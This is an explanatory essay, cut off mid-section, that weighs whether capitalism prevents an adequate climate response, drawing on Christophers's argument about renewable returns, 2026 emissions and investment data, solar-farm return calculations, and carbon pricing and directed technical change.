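# Whether Capitalism Prevents an Adequate Response to Climate Catastrophe

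## The claim, its premises and the state of the climate response

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which accumulates in the atmosphere and warms the planet. Governments have negotiated over this since the early 1990s, and in the 2015 Paris Agreement they pledged to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. Present policies will achieve neither. Many writers blame capitalism. They argue that an economy run for private profit cannot cut fossil fuel use fast enough, because the cuts are costly to firms, investors and the states that depend on them. Their critics attribute the delay to weak policy, rivalry between states and voters' dislike of costs, and point out that capitalist societies have accepted heavy costs before.

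The more careful versions of the claim make a structural-constraint argument, which holds that the rules of a profit-driven economy prevent an adequate response to climate change even if nobody in it is greedy or short-sighted. A chief executive who worries about the climate still has to raise capital, and a minister who worries about it still needs jobs and tax revenue. Whether the argument is true depends on what "capitalism" and "prevent" mean, and on several premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

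### Capitalism, markets, industry and growth

In *Capitalism and the Very Long Term* (2025), the philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh defines capitalism as an economic structure in which private owners, under market competition, make most decisions about production. In a command economy, by contrast, officials use political authority to decide what to produce, and they face no competitors. Under some forms of market socialism, cooperatives compete for customers, but their members have a say because they work there, not because they hold shares. Under feudalism, the power to decide depended largely on birth.

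On this definition, capitalism is a matter of degree. Venkatesh calls pure capitalism a fiction, since states and other bodies always produce a good deal themselves, and uses "capitalism" to mean mixed economies in which capitalist decision-making is dominant.

Markets and industry, then, can both exist without capitalism. Soviet steelworks belonged to the state and still burned coal. Economic growth is also distinct from capitalism. Venkatesh accepts that unprecedented growth has accompanied capitalism, but notes that it also coincided with scientific breakthroughs, fossil fuels and colonisation, which makes it hard for historians to tell how much each contributed to growth. It is equally hard to tell how much each contributed to emissions. If any industrial society would burn coal for as long as coal is the cheapest source of energy, a change of ownership alone would not end its use.

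Defining capitalism by degrees can also make the structural-constraint argument impossible to disprove. Venkatesh suggests that taxing or regulating pollution already makes an economy a little less capitalist, because the state then has a hand in what owners produce. By that standard, every successful climate policy is a step away from capitalism, and an advocate could dismiss any counterexample by saying that whatever worked was not capitalism. The argument is worth discussing only if some evidence could count against it, so it should mean that no adequate response is possible while private owners still make *most* decisions about production. Owners can still make most of those decisions under a carbon price (a tax on emissions, or the market price of a limited number of permits to emit) or with a publicly owned electricity grid.

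### Externalities, public goods and free riding

Suppose a plant earns its owner 10 a year and causes 30 a year in damage to other people. The plant leaves society 20 a year worse off, but the owner keeps it running because he collects the 10 and pays none of the 30. Economists call the damage an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

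Suppose also that a filter costing 4 a year would stop all the damage. The owner would still earn 6 with the filter, but would earn 10 without it, and so does not buy it unless there is a law or a tax. A scrupulous owner who bought it anyway would have an expense that competitors avoid, and might lose the business to them. Venkatesh similarly describes a coal-burning firm as weighing the price of fuel against its revenue, because it would otherwise lose out to rivals, and ignoring the harm to the climate and to people's lungs.

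With a tax equal to the damage, the owner loses 20 by running without the filter and makes a profit of 6 by running with it, so the owner buys the filter. The government achieves this without confiscating anything or needing anyone to become more ethical.

Free riding can stop the victims from settling the matter without a government. Thirty neighbours who each suffer damage of 1 could buy the filter themselves for about 0.13 each. But a neighbour who contributes nothing while the others pay, a free rider, enjoys the same clean air. If enough neighbours do this, nobody buys the filter. The problem arises because clean air is a public good, meaning that nobody can shut a neighbour out of it and one person's use leaves no less for the rest. A stable climate is a global public good, and many of the people who would benefit from it are not yet born and cannot pay anyone today. Venkatesh's wider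 case about the very long term starts from this problem.

Governments can free ride too. If the thirty neighbours were thirty countries, the country with the plant would pay 4 for the filter and spare itself damage of only 1, so a government that cares only about its own citizens would not require it. The same is true if the government owns the plant. Part of the climate problem would therefore remain after private ownership ended, unless the new owners cared more about foreigners or found a way to make binding agreements with one another.

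### Four meanings of "unachievable"

Someone who calls an adequate response unachievable under capitalism may mean any of four things, and each would need different evidence to refute it.

The strongest version of the claim is that no predominantly capitalist economy could, even in principle, do what is needed. A single capitalist economy that cut its emissions to near zero and kept them there, including emissions from the goods it imports, would refute this. Deep cuts sustained over decades would not refute the claim but would make it hard to believe.

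Success might instead be *impossible in the time left*. Capitalism could complete the transition in a century and still fail, because CO2 accumulates in the meantime. To answer this version of the claim, it isn't enough to point to slow progress. Someone who rejects it has to show that large emitters are cutting emissions at the yearly rate the climate targets require, or that clean energy is growing fast enough to produce such cuts soon. But if the time is too short for any economic system, capitalism's failure is no reason to prefer another one.

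A third group of writers argues that success is *less likely under capitalism than under a reachable alternative*. Because this claim is about odds, no single capitalist success or failure can settle it. The relevant evidence is how planned and publicly owned economies have dealt with pollution, and how long it takes to replace one economic system with another. If the alternatives pollute as much, or would take forty years to establish, the claim is false even if capitalism's prospects are poor.

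The mildest version is that success is *impossible unless policy makes clean production profitable*. The owner in the example doesn't buy the filter until the tax takes effect, and few economists would expect otherwise. To refute this version, one would have to find firms cutting emissions enough without taxes, subsidies or rules, perhaps because clean energy had become cheaper for every use. Someone can accept this version and be entirely content with capitalism, provided that governments adopt the necessary policy.

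Much of the disagreement arises because people switch between these versions of the claim. The plentiful evidence that unregulated firms pollute strongly supports the mildest version but offers little support for the boldest.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the structural-constraint argument runs as follows.

1. Competing firms cannot for long choose a course that earns less than the alternatives, and cutting emissions fast enough earns less (the *profit premise*).
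2. So firms will not cut emissions fast enough unless governments make them.
3. Governments depend on private investment for jobs and taxes, so they cannot impose costs that would make investors withdraw (the *investment premise*).
4. Owners of fossil assets have the means and the motive to block policies that would destroy the value of those assets (the *power premise*).
5. So governments will not make firms cut emissions fast enough, and the response is inadequate.
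6. Capitalism needs continual growth, and growth cancels too much of what cleaner technology saves (the *growth premise*). So the response is inadequate even where governments do correct their firms.
7. States that compete economically and militarily will not accept costs that their rivals avoid (the *rivalry premise*). So the response is inadequate even where each government could master its own firms and investors.
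8. Some other economic system, which people could reach in time, would do better (the *comparison premise*).
9. So capitalism in particular stands in the way, and replacing it would improve the odds.

The profit premise does not by itself establish inaction. Its first half, about competition, is fairly stable. Its second half, that fast cuts earn less, depends on prices, which change with technology and policy. The tax on the plant made the cleaner course the more profitable one without weakening competition. Getting from step 2 to step 5 therefore requires showing that governments cannot or will not act as the government in that example did.

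The investment premise is that governments cannot respond adequately because investors would withdraw their capital, and the power premise is that they will not because business has too much political influence. Either would be enough to establish the claim if it were strong enough, but they call for different evidence. Testing the first means checking whether capital leaves when governments impose costs, while testing the second means examining lobbying, party funding and the fate of particular bills. Venkatesh relies on both. He expects capitalists to resist costly reforms through capital strikes, in which owners hold back investment, and also through lobbying, campaign funding and their ownership of much of the media. He concedes that governments have nonetheless passed child labour laws and environmental rules that owners opposed. Both premises therefore depend on how much cost a government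 can impose before investors or lobbyists defeat it, and whether that is enough to protect the climate.

The growth premise supports the conclusion by a separate route. If output grows by 3% a year, emissions per unit of output have to fall by about 3% a year just to keep total emissions level, however firmly the government regulates. The rivalry premise provides a third route, which the thirty countries have already illustrated. Proving that a government can tax carbon heavily without frightening investors would therefore answer step 3 but not steps 6 and 7. The three doubtful routes together make the conclusion more likely than any one of them would alone, but they do not make it certain.

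Everything up to step 7 could be true and capitalism might still not be to blame, because showing that one system is failing does not show that another would do better. The comparison premise adds that another system would perform better and would arrive in time. The timing condition is hard to meet for climate because the targets that count fall due in the 2030s. The rivalry premise depends most on the comparison premise, since publicly owned economies can be rivals too. Venkatesh, who is sympathetic to replacing capitalism, is more confident that societies should reduce its extent than that they should end its predominance, and he does not try to design a successor.

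### Who argues what

Critics who blame capitalism rely on different premises. James O'Connor, an American economist, argued in the 1980s that firms degrade the natural conditions on which their own production depends, which raises costs for business as a whole. The sociologist John Bellamy Foster draws on Marx's remarks about exhausted soils to describe a rift between human economies and natural cycles that the endless accumulation of capital keeps widening. Kohei Saito, a Japanese philosopher, also starts from Marx and argues for degrowth, a planned reduction of material and energy use in rich countries, with redistribution to protect welfare. Foster's and Saito's arguments both depend on the growth premise. Andreas Malm, a Swedish human ecologist, argues that British mill owners switched from water power to coal because steam gave them control over workers, and that fossil fuel has been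 bound up with the power of capital ever since. The journalist Naomi Klein concentrates on lobbying, trade rules and the deregulation of recent decades, so some of her evidence counts against one kind of capitalism more than against capitalism as such. Brett Christophers, a geographer, relies most directly on the profit premise. He argues that investors go by expected returns, and that the returns on wind and solar power are too low, however cheap their electricity.

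Their opponents also doubt that markets can solve the problem unaided. Mark Jaccard, a Canadian energy economist, thinks the belief that capitalism must end first distracts from the carbon prices and flexible regulations that would clean up electricity and transport. Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator who has chaired the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of companies and other organisations, argues that the necessary technologies exist or are nearly ready and would cost a small share of income if governments set the right prices and standards. The economist Alessio Terzi defends growth itself, arguing that it is the source of the innovation the transition needs and that voters will not keep supporting the transition without it. All three accept that the transition cannot succeed unless policy makes clean production profitable. They differ from the first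 group mainly over whether capitalist states can be expected to adopt strong enough policies and keep them in place for long enough, and whether growth would undo the effects of those policies.

### The position in late 2026

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that CO2 emissions from fossil fuels will fall 0.4% this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. It attributes the fall to the expansion of solar and wind power and to the conflict in Iran, whose shock to energy supplies probably explains most of a 1.9% fall in emissions from oil. Coal emissions are still rising, by 0.6%. The climate scientist Glen Peters commented that a drop in one year is "not a peak unless it is driven by structural change". The war's effect on emissions is weak evidence for either side, since no government chose the war as climate policy. The growth of clean energy is stronger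 evidence, but solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, which is still too little for a lasting decline in emissions.

Total CO2 emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, rise from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to 43.3 billion in 2026. Drier conditions in Southeast Asia, linked to the onset of El Niño, have increased emissions from peat fires and damaged forests. The Global Carbon Project estimates that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes of CO2 before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Growth in total CO2 emissions has nevertheless slowed, from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% a year in the latest one.

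The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares such trends with governments' targets each year in its Emissions Gap Report. In the 2026 edition, published in October, UNEP gives up hope of limiting warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot. IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), a summary by an Austrian research institute whose staff helped write the report, gives 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.6°C if countries deliver all their pledges and continue with similar effort. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) also gave 2.8°C under current policies, but 2.3–2.5°C under the pledges. IIASA attributes the worse outlook to changes in participation in the Paris Agreement and revised estimates of past emissions, and says the new pledges have made a negligible difference.

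The report's executive summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints, sets out two benchmarks for how fast an adequate response would have to be. The stricter path keeps the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as still possible and has about an even chance of bringing warming back to that level by 2100. The looser one keeps warming below 2°C. All cuts in the table are for all greenhouse gases combined and are measured against 2025 levels.

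| Path | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 | Cut by 2040 | Average cut per year to 2035 | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National pledges, delivered in full | 5–8% | 11–15% | – | 1.2–1.6% | 2.6°C this century |
| Below 2°C | 11% | 24% | 37% | 2.7% | 66% chance of a peak no higher than 1.9°C |
| Lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% | 69% | 5.7% | 66% chance of a peak no higher than 1.7–1.8°C |

The yearly figure for the strictest path is UNEP's; the other two follow from the cuts by 2035. Even if every country met its pledges, emissions would fall by only about half as much as the looser path requires by 2035, so the present response is inadequate by either standard. The choice of standard still matters a great deal for the claim that success is impossible in the time left, because cutting emissions by 5.7% a year for a decade is far harder than cutting them by 2.7%. Showing that capitalism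 cannot achieve the faster rate would not show that it will fail at the slower one.

Some of the evidence on speed is encouraging. According to the executive summary, solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, and IIASA quotes a contributor to the report as saying that renewables are the only area of climate action on track for 2030. Some of this progress is hard to credit to capitalism alone. According to the Global Carbon Project, half of the emissions avoided through renewable energy and electric vehicles were avoided in China. Private firms there compete fiercely to make solar panels and cars, but the state owns most of the large power companies and banks.

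The strictest path also relies on removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the atmosphere over the century, more than eight years of fossil emissions at the present rate. Replanted forests already remove substantial amounts, but deforestation releases more than they absorb. The Global Carbon Project estimates that newer methods currently remove less CO2 in a year than fossil sources emit in thirty minutes. Solar farms can sell their electricity, but removing CO2 mostly yields a public good, so private firms will do it on that scale only if governments pay or require them to.

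## Whether competing firms can afford to cut emissions

Many people accept the profit premise's account of competition but deny that fast emissions cuts earn less. They point out that new solar and wind farms produce electricity more cheaply than new coal or gas plants in most of the world, so the pursuit of profit should clean up the power supply. Christophers, a geographer, responds in *The Price Is Wrong* (2024) that the returns on wind and solar power are too low.

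### The penalty for accepting less

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a project that earns 5%, or $5 million a year, indefinitely, while investors can earn 8% on equally risky investments elsewhere. Since $62.5 million invested elsewhere would also earn $5 million a year, nobody will pay more than that for the project, and the shareholders have lost $37.5 million. If the managers keep doing this, the share price falls and new shares raise less money. Lenders charge more because the company has less income left over after paying interest. Eventually an activist investor may buy a stake and campaign for new managers, or a rival may buy the whole company and redirect its spending.

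These penalties take effect slowly. A company with little debt and large profits from its existing assets can pay for unpopular projects for years without raising outside capital. Shareholders often can't tell a bad project from a promising one until the results come in, and courts seldom overrule directors' commercial judgment. The size of the penalty also depends on the 8% return that investors require. If the project were so safe that they would accept 5%, it would be worth the full $100 million.

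The growth of index funds, which buy every company in a stock market index, may give managers of large companies still more freedom. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Investment 2026* reports that institutional investors now own nearly 60% of the ten largest listed energy companies, up from 18% in 2020. It attributes much of the change to index investing, which brings money to large companies whatever their strategy. Smaller companies outside the main indices, including many renewable energy firms, may have to pay more for capital.

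Competition also protects existing plants. The owner of a coal plant has already paid to build it, and loses money by closing it as long as electricity sells for more than the cost of coal, labour and repairs. A new solar farm may produce electricity more cheaply than a new coal plant, but not cheaply enough to force an old one to close. Cutting emissions fast requires many such closures, so the falling cost of clean power speeds the transition less than comparisons between new plants suggest.

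### Why cheap power can be a poor investment

Christophers starts with the returns developers can expect. He put typical returns on wind and solar at 5–8% a year in *Are markets the right tool for decarbonizing*, an interview with the energy journalist David Roberts. *Webinar Summary*, Liu's account of a talk Christophers gave in October 2024, gives 5–7%. A 6% return is attractive when bank deposits pay nothing, but not when they pay 5%. Christophers contrasts the returns on wind and solar with the 15% or more that he says large oil and gas companies expect.

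Falling costs have not raised these returns much, because developers compete on price alone. One plant's electricity is the same as another's, entry is easy, and no cartel restricts output as OPEC does for oil. Governments encourage the competition by auctioning long-term contracts to whoever will accept the lowest price. Developers also lose some of the savings when they build far from customers. Christophers says that land in Wyoming costs about 1% as much as land in New Jersey, but a wind farm in Wyoming has to pay more to deliver its electricity.

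Another difficulty is the way wholesale electricity markets set prices. In most of Europe and large parts of the Americas, generators offer power for each hour of the following day. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets expected demand, then pays every accepted generator the price of the most expensive offer it accepted. Solar and wind farms burn no fuel, so they can offer their output for almost nothing. If the operator also needs a gas plant, every generator receives the gas plant's price. If solar and wind meet demand on their own, the price may drop to zero, or below zero where subsidies reward each unit generated.

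A solar farm sells most of its output when other solar farms are selling too. Its *capture price*, the average price it receives for the electricity it produces, can therefore be well below the market average. Suppose electricity sells for $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in the eight sunniest hours of the day and $60 in the other sixteen. The average over the day is $50, but a solar farm that produces five sixths of its output in the sunny hours receives an average of $35. Each additional solar farm lowers the midday price further for all of them.

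Lenders dislike this uncertainty even more than developers do. Developers typically borrow 60–90% of the cost of a project, and the bank wants to know what price they will get for their electricity over the next decade or more. Gas plants also face volatile prices, but electricity usually gets cheaper because gas has, so their costs fall along with their revenue, which partly protects them. A solar farm's main cost is repaying the money that built it, and that does not fall when electricity prices do.

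Christophers concludes that private companies will not build wind and solar power fast enough unless governments keep supporting their revenue. He would prefer governments to own the plants, but he is less sure about the solution than about the problem, and told Roberts that he did not feel he had the answer.

### The return on a solar farm

A hypothetical one-megawatt solar farm costs $1 million to build and $15,000 a year to run, and it produces 1,752 MWh a year for 25 years. At $50 per MWh, it earns $87,600 a year, or $72,600 after running costs. Its internal rate of return is about 5.2%, which is the interest rate at which a bank account opened with $1 million could pay out $72,600 a year and be empty after 25 years. The table, which leaves out tax and inflation, shows how the return changes with the electricity price, the construction cost and a fixed-price contract.

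| Case | Price per MWh | Yearly income after running costs | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market price | $50 | $72,600 | 5.2% |
| Capture price | $35 | $46,320 | 1.2% |
| Capture price with more storage on the grid | $42.50 | $59,460 | 3.3% |
| Capture price, farm built for $700,000 | $35 | $46,320 | 4.3% |
| Contract for 15 years, then capture price | $50, then $35 | $72,600, then $46,320 | 4.2% |

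A price drop of 30% removes more than three quarters of the return, because the construction cost stays the same. This is the best case for Christophers's argument. Standard estimates of the cost of electricity already include a return for investors. If investors require 5%, this farm breaks even at about $49 per MWh, so it is both cheap and profitable enough at a market price of $50. It does not earn the required return if its capture price, the average price it receives for its power, is only $35. A comparison of generating costs does not show this gap between the capture price and the market average. Whether cheap power is profitable therefore depends on whether capture prices fall faster than costs.

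The IEA puts the average investment in solar capacity at about $0.7 million per megawatt, down roughly 80% in ten years. At that cost, the farm earns 4.3% even at the low capture price.

Storage can also raise the capture price. Batteries add to demand when they charge at midday, when solar power is plentiful, and add to supply when they discharge in the evening. If they raised the midday price from $30 to $40 and lowered the price at other times from $60 to $55, the market average would still be $50, but the solar farm would receive $42.50. Roberts put this objection to Christophers, who conceded that he had not studied the economics of storage in detail. Christophers added that a manager who runs a New York utility's storage business thinks volatile prices make batteries just as hard to finance. Competition among batteries narrows the price gap they profit from, but this has not put investors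 off so far. The IEA expects spending on grid batteries to rise by over 35% in 2026, to more than $100 billion, and this spending has grown fastest where zero or negative prices have become common.

### What a fixed-price contract changes

Under a contract for difference, a government-backed body guarantees the farm a price, say $50. If the farm's electricity sells for only $35, the body pays the missing $15, which comes to $26,280 a year for the farm in the example. In the usual two-way version, the farm pays back the surplus when the market price exceeds $50. If the guaranteed price lasts for fifteen years and the farm then sells at $35, it earns 4.2% over its whole life, compared with 1.2% without the contract.

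The contract also lets the farm borrow more. Suppose it guaranteed $50 for all 25 years and a bank therefore lent $750,000 at 4%. The loan payments would be about $48,000 a year, leaving the owners $24,600 a year, an 8.6% return on the $250,000 they invested. Without the contract, a bank that feared a price of $35 would refuse a loan of that size, because the farm's income at that price, $46,320, would not cover the payments. Even with the contract, an interest rate of 6% would cut the owners' return to 2.7%. Solar and wind power are therefore unusually vulnerable to events that raise long-term borrowing costs, as this year's war in the Middle East has done.

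Companies can offer similar contracts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy electricity from wind and solar farms at fixed prices for a decade or more, and technology firms signed about 40% of the world's corporate power purchase agreements in 2025. Christophers doubts that these contracts can replace public support. He argues that few buyers are large and creditworthy enough for a bank to rely on a twelve-year contract with them, and that those few can make thousands of developers compete for their business.

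Michael Barnard, a consultant, argues in CleanTechnica's *Capitalism at a Crossroads* that governments may not need to own the plants if contracts solve the problem. He accepts most of Christophers's diagnosis but thinks long-term contracts, green banks and public investment in grids would attract enough private money. Christophers himself calls contracts for difference the "gold standard" of renewable support, but he objects that taxpayers who carry the risk should also receive the profits, and that governments can usually borrow more cheaply than companies. A government that borrows at 4% would gain from a plant returning 5.2%, while a private investor who wants 8% would turn it down.

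But public ownership would not raise the midday price of electricity. At a capture price of $35, the government's farm would earn 1.2%, less than the government pays to borrow. Building it might still be right, because the public would benefit from cleaner air and a more stable climate, but the public would then be paying the same subsidy in a different form. The case for public ownership is strongest for projects that earn more than the government's borrowing cost but less than private investors demand. A credible contract makes many of these projects viable for private investors.

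Christophers's argument therefore strongly supports the mildest version of the claim about capitalism, that an adequate response is impossible unless policy makes clean production profitable. To defend a bolder version, he also needs the premise that capitalist governments will not support clean power generously enough or for long enough.

### Oil companies and banks that changed course

In 2020 BP said it would cut its oil and gas output by 40% within ten years and raise its low-carbon investment to about $5 billion a year. In 2023, after a year of record profits from oil and gas, it reduced the planned cut to 25%. Its shares lagged behind its rivals' shares, and the activist fund Elliott Management bought a large stake. In February 2025 BP abandoned the cut, raised its planned oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year and reduced its planned spending on the energy transition by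 more than $5 billion a year. Shell had said in 2021 that its oil output would fall by 1–2% a year. Under a new chief executive, it decided in 2023 to keep output steady and pay shareholders more.

Both companies behaved much as the claim about competition predicts. For more than four years, BP's managers pursued a strategy that shareholders disliked, which suggests roughly how long large companies are free to do so. The case is less clear as evidence about clean energy, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine made oil far more profitable than people had expected in 2020, and BP had other weaknesses. In February 2026, a year after its return to oil, BP suspended its share buybacks while the other large oil companies continued theirs.

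The reversals also had less effect on emissions than on the companies' reputations. Other firms can build the wind farms that BP no longer wants, and BP has sold its American onshore wind business to one of them. If BP had cut its oil output as planned, other producers, many of them state-owned, would have replaced some of the lost supply. A single company's retreat shows that oil companies are poorly suited to carrying out the transition, but not whether the economy as a whole invests enough in it.

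Banks made similar promises. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021 with United Nations support, pledged to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. The largest American banks left around the beginning of 2025, and the alliance disbanded that October. The IEA attributes its end to the threat of legal action, so politics may have mattered more than profit.

The IEA then compared lending by former members and by banks that had never joined. It counted only project finance, meaning loans that a project repays from its own income. Project finance for low-emissions power rose by 51% in 2025, and renewable projects gained about equally from both groups. The IEA infers that banks lend for renewables because they expect good returns, supported by policy. This confirms that profit governs lending, but it counts against the idea that clean power is unprofitable.

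Lending for fossil-fuelled power differed more, staying flat among former members of the alliance and more than tripling in 2025 among banks that had never joined. Membership may have had some effect, or the two groups may serve different customers. The project finance figures also leave out ordinary loans and bonds for whole companies, which matter a great deal to the oil industry. *Global Banks’ Financing of the Energy Transition Has Stalled* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports a broader count by the research firm BloombergNEF, which found that large banks put 89 cents into low-carbon energy in 2024 for every dollar they put into fossil fuels, almost the same as in 2023.

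### Where investors put their money

Low returns do not seem to have kept capital away from clean energy. The IEA expects the world to invest $3.4 trillion in energy in 2026, with about $2.2 trillion going to renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, low-emissions fuels, efficiency and electrification, and about $1.2 trillion to oil, gas and coal. According to the IEA (2025), the world spent 30% more on supplying fossil fuels in 2015 than on electricity generation, grids and storage. By 2025 it was spending about 50% more on electricity than on fossil fuels.

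The $2.2 trillion overstates what competing firms invest in clean production. It includes about $550 billion for grids, whose owners mostly earn regulated returns, and roughly $350 billion for efficiency, much of which households pay for. Renewable power projects receive about $665 billion, including $365 billion for solar. Total spending on renewables has fallen since 2024, partly because equipment has become cheaper and partly because the United States and China have made projects riskier for developers. The Sierra Club's *Can Markets Stop the Climate Crisis?* (2024) cited an IEA projection that moving electricity off fossil fuels would require $1.3 trillion a year for renewables. Present spending is about half that, although each dollar now buys more capacity than it did when the IEA made the projection.

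Christophers accepts that investment is high but attributes most of it to public support and to China, where he says state-owned companies do almost all the wind development. The effects of recent policy changes back his claim about public support. The IEA expects American investment in solar power to fall by a fifth in 2026 as federal tax credits end. In China, developers hurried to finish projects before a reform that exposed them to market prices, and solar installations in the first quarter of 2026 were 31% lower than a year earlier.

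But private investors do finance energy projects when the terms are right. Commercial sources financed 85% of energy projects in advanced economies in 2025, according to the IEA's *The financial choices shaping our energy futures* (2026). Specialist clean energy funds held $92 billion they had raised but not yet invested. The IEA takes this as a sign that investors want more deals than they can find. The funds may also be holding the money because too few projects meet their required returns, but Barnard points to slow permits and long queues for grid connections, which would delay even a very profitable project.

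Many of these investors, unlike an oil company, care more about steady returns than high ones. A solar farm with a guaranteed price resembles a bond, and a pension fund that has to pay out fixed sums for decades may prefer a steady 6% to a risky 15%. Christophers grants that some pension funds and developers are content with low, stable returns. Comparing returns can also mislead, because the result depends on whose return one measures. The solar farm in the example earned 5.2% on its full cost and 8.6% for its owners, at the same output and price.

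Oil companies' returns vary widely. When the pandemic cut demand in 2020, BP lost about $20 billion and Shell about $22 billion. Shares in fossil fuel companies have done very well since 2022, but in 2025 shares in renewable energy companies rose faster than the overall market. The large oil companies have cut their annual spending on new and existing fields by more than half since 2013–14 and pay out much of their cash as dividends and buybacks. World investment in oil supply will fall for the third year in a row in 2026, to less than $500 billion, despite the high prices caused by the war. Companies would probably be developing more projects if those returning 15% were plentiful and safe.

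Investors still back fossil fuels where urgent demand makes them profitable. Private companies invested $106 billion in fossil-fuelled power stations in 2025, 60% more than in 2020. Orders for gas plants reached a 25-year high, largely because American data centres need electricity sooner than the grid can supply it. Many of the same technology firms also buy wind and solar power, so low returns on renewables do not explain the boom. They choose gas when they value a reliable supply at short notice more than a low price, and they pay little or nothing for the emissions.

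### Where capital is expensive

The profit premise is most convincing in poorer countries. According to the IEA, capital for energy projects in emerging and developing economies outside China costs at least twice as much as in advanced economies. In the example, a solar farm's break-even price rises from $49 per MWh to $71 if investors require a 10% return instead of 5%, even though the panels and sunshine are the same. Expensive capital raises a gas plant's break-even price less, because construction is a smaller share of its total cost and fuel is a larger one.

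Public ownership offers less help in these countries because many of their governments are also heavily in debt and pay high interest. Christophers told Roberts that he therefore had little hope of a large green state in much of the global South, and that rich countries' governments would have to provide the money. Emerging and developing economies outside China have about two thirds of the world's people but receive less than 30% of global energy investment.

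Households and businesses in Pakistan have nevertheless avoided some of these obstacles. When imported gas became expensive and the grid unreliable, they bought solar panels for their own roofs. Using their own electricity saves them the full retail price of grid power, so a low wholesale price at midday matters little to them. The panels are therefore a good investment, even without a contract, for people who can afford them and use the power themselves. In the 2025 financial year, Pakistan's power stations generated 40% less electricity from imported liquefied gas than in 2022.

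## Whether taxes, subsidies and rules can make clean production pay

Most critics of the profit premise agree that competing firms follow profit, but add that governments strongly influence what is profitable. With the same panels and sunshine, the solar farm in the earlier example returned 1.2% when it sold at its capture price and 4.2% with a fifteen-year contract.

Contracts and subsidies raise the income of clean plants, while a carbon price raises the cost of running dirty ones, including the existing plants that cheap solar power struggles most to displace.

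### How a carbon price changes which plants run

Suppose a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per MWh of electricity and a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes. Running costs, including fuel, are $30 per MWh for coal and $45 for gas. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first, so the coal plant runs most of the time and the gas plant runs only when demand is high.

A carbon price of *p* dollars per tonne raises the coal plant's cost to 30 + 0.9*p* and the gas plant's to 45 + 0.4*p*. The two costs are equal when 0.5*p* = 15, so coal costs more than gas at any carbon price above $30 per tonne. The table also shows both plants' costs at two actual average carbon prices. The worldwide average, where emissions have a price, is nearly $21, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). The average in Europe and Central Asia is $68, according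 to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

| Carbon price per tonne | Coal plant's cost per MWh | Gas plant's cost per MWh | Runs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30.00 | $45.00 | Coal |
| $21 | $48.90 | $53.40 | Coal |
| $30 | $57.00 | $57.00 | Either |
| $68 | $91.20 | $72.20 | Gas |

Generating a MWh from gas instead of coal emits 56% less CO2, and if both plants already exist, the switch can happen within a day. The coal plant then sells power for fewer hours a year. Once its sales no longer cover wages and repairs, the owner saves money by closing it.

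The carbon price at which gas becomes cheaper than coal depends on fuel costs. If a gas shortage doubled the gas plant's running cost to $90, coal would stay cheaper until the carbon price reached $120.

A carbon price also helps wind and solar farms, because it raises the market price of electricity whenever a fossil-fuelled plant sets that price. A carbon price of $30 per tonne adds $12 per MWh to the gas plant's cost. If a gas plant set the price whenever the solar farm was selling, the farm's return at its capture price would rise from 1.2% to about 4.5%. But a carbon price doesn't raise the market price at midday if solar and wind meet all demand. It therefore helps new solar farms less as more are built, and does not fully solve the problem Christophers describes.

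Governments can set a carbon price in two ways. With a tax, they fix the price, and emissions fall by as much as firms find worthwhile. With an emissions trading system, they issue a limited number of permits, each good for one tonne, and let firms trade them. The limit fixes total emissions, and the price varies. Permits discourage pollution even when governments give them away, because a plant that emits a tonne less can sell the spare permit. But giving them away hands polluters money that an auction would have raised for the public.

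### Why research follows past research

A carbon price that only shifted production among existing plants would have to stay high permanently. In the longer run, much depends on whether the price changes what people invent. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) presents an economic model of how people choose what to invent.

In the model, an economy combines a clean and a dirty input, such as energy from wind and energy from coal. Scientists decide each period which of the two to improve. A scientist who succeeds builds on the best existing machine and earns a monopoly profit from the better version for one period. Scientists compare the expected profit from clean research, Π_c, with that from dirty research, Π_d:

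Π_c / Π_d = (η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

Here η is the chance that research succeeds, *p* the price of the input, *L* the number of workers who use the machines, and *A* the productivity achieved by earlier research. The constant α measures how much production relies on machines and equals one third in the simulations. The last term favours the more advanced technology, because improving a good machine is worth more than improving a poor one by the same percentage, while the price term favours the less advanced technology, because its output is scarcer and sells for more.

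The balance between these forces depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty inputs when relative prices change. An elasticity of 3 means that if the dirty input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the clean one, buyers use about 3% less of it relative to the clean one. When the elasticity is above 1, researchers favor the more advanced technology. Fossil fuels had a long head start, so without government intervention scientists work only on dirty technology, which becomes even more advanced. Dirty production keeps growing until the environment passes a point from which it cannot recover. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the market might avoid this by itself if a fuel becomes so scarce and expensive that researchers turn to alternatives. They doubt that coal will run short soon enough.

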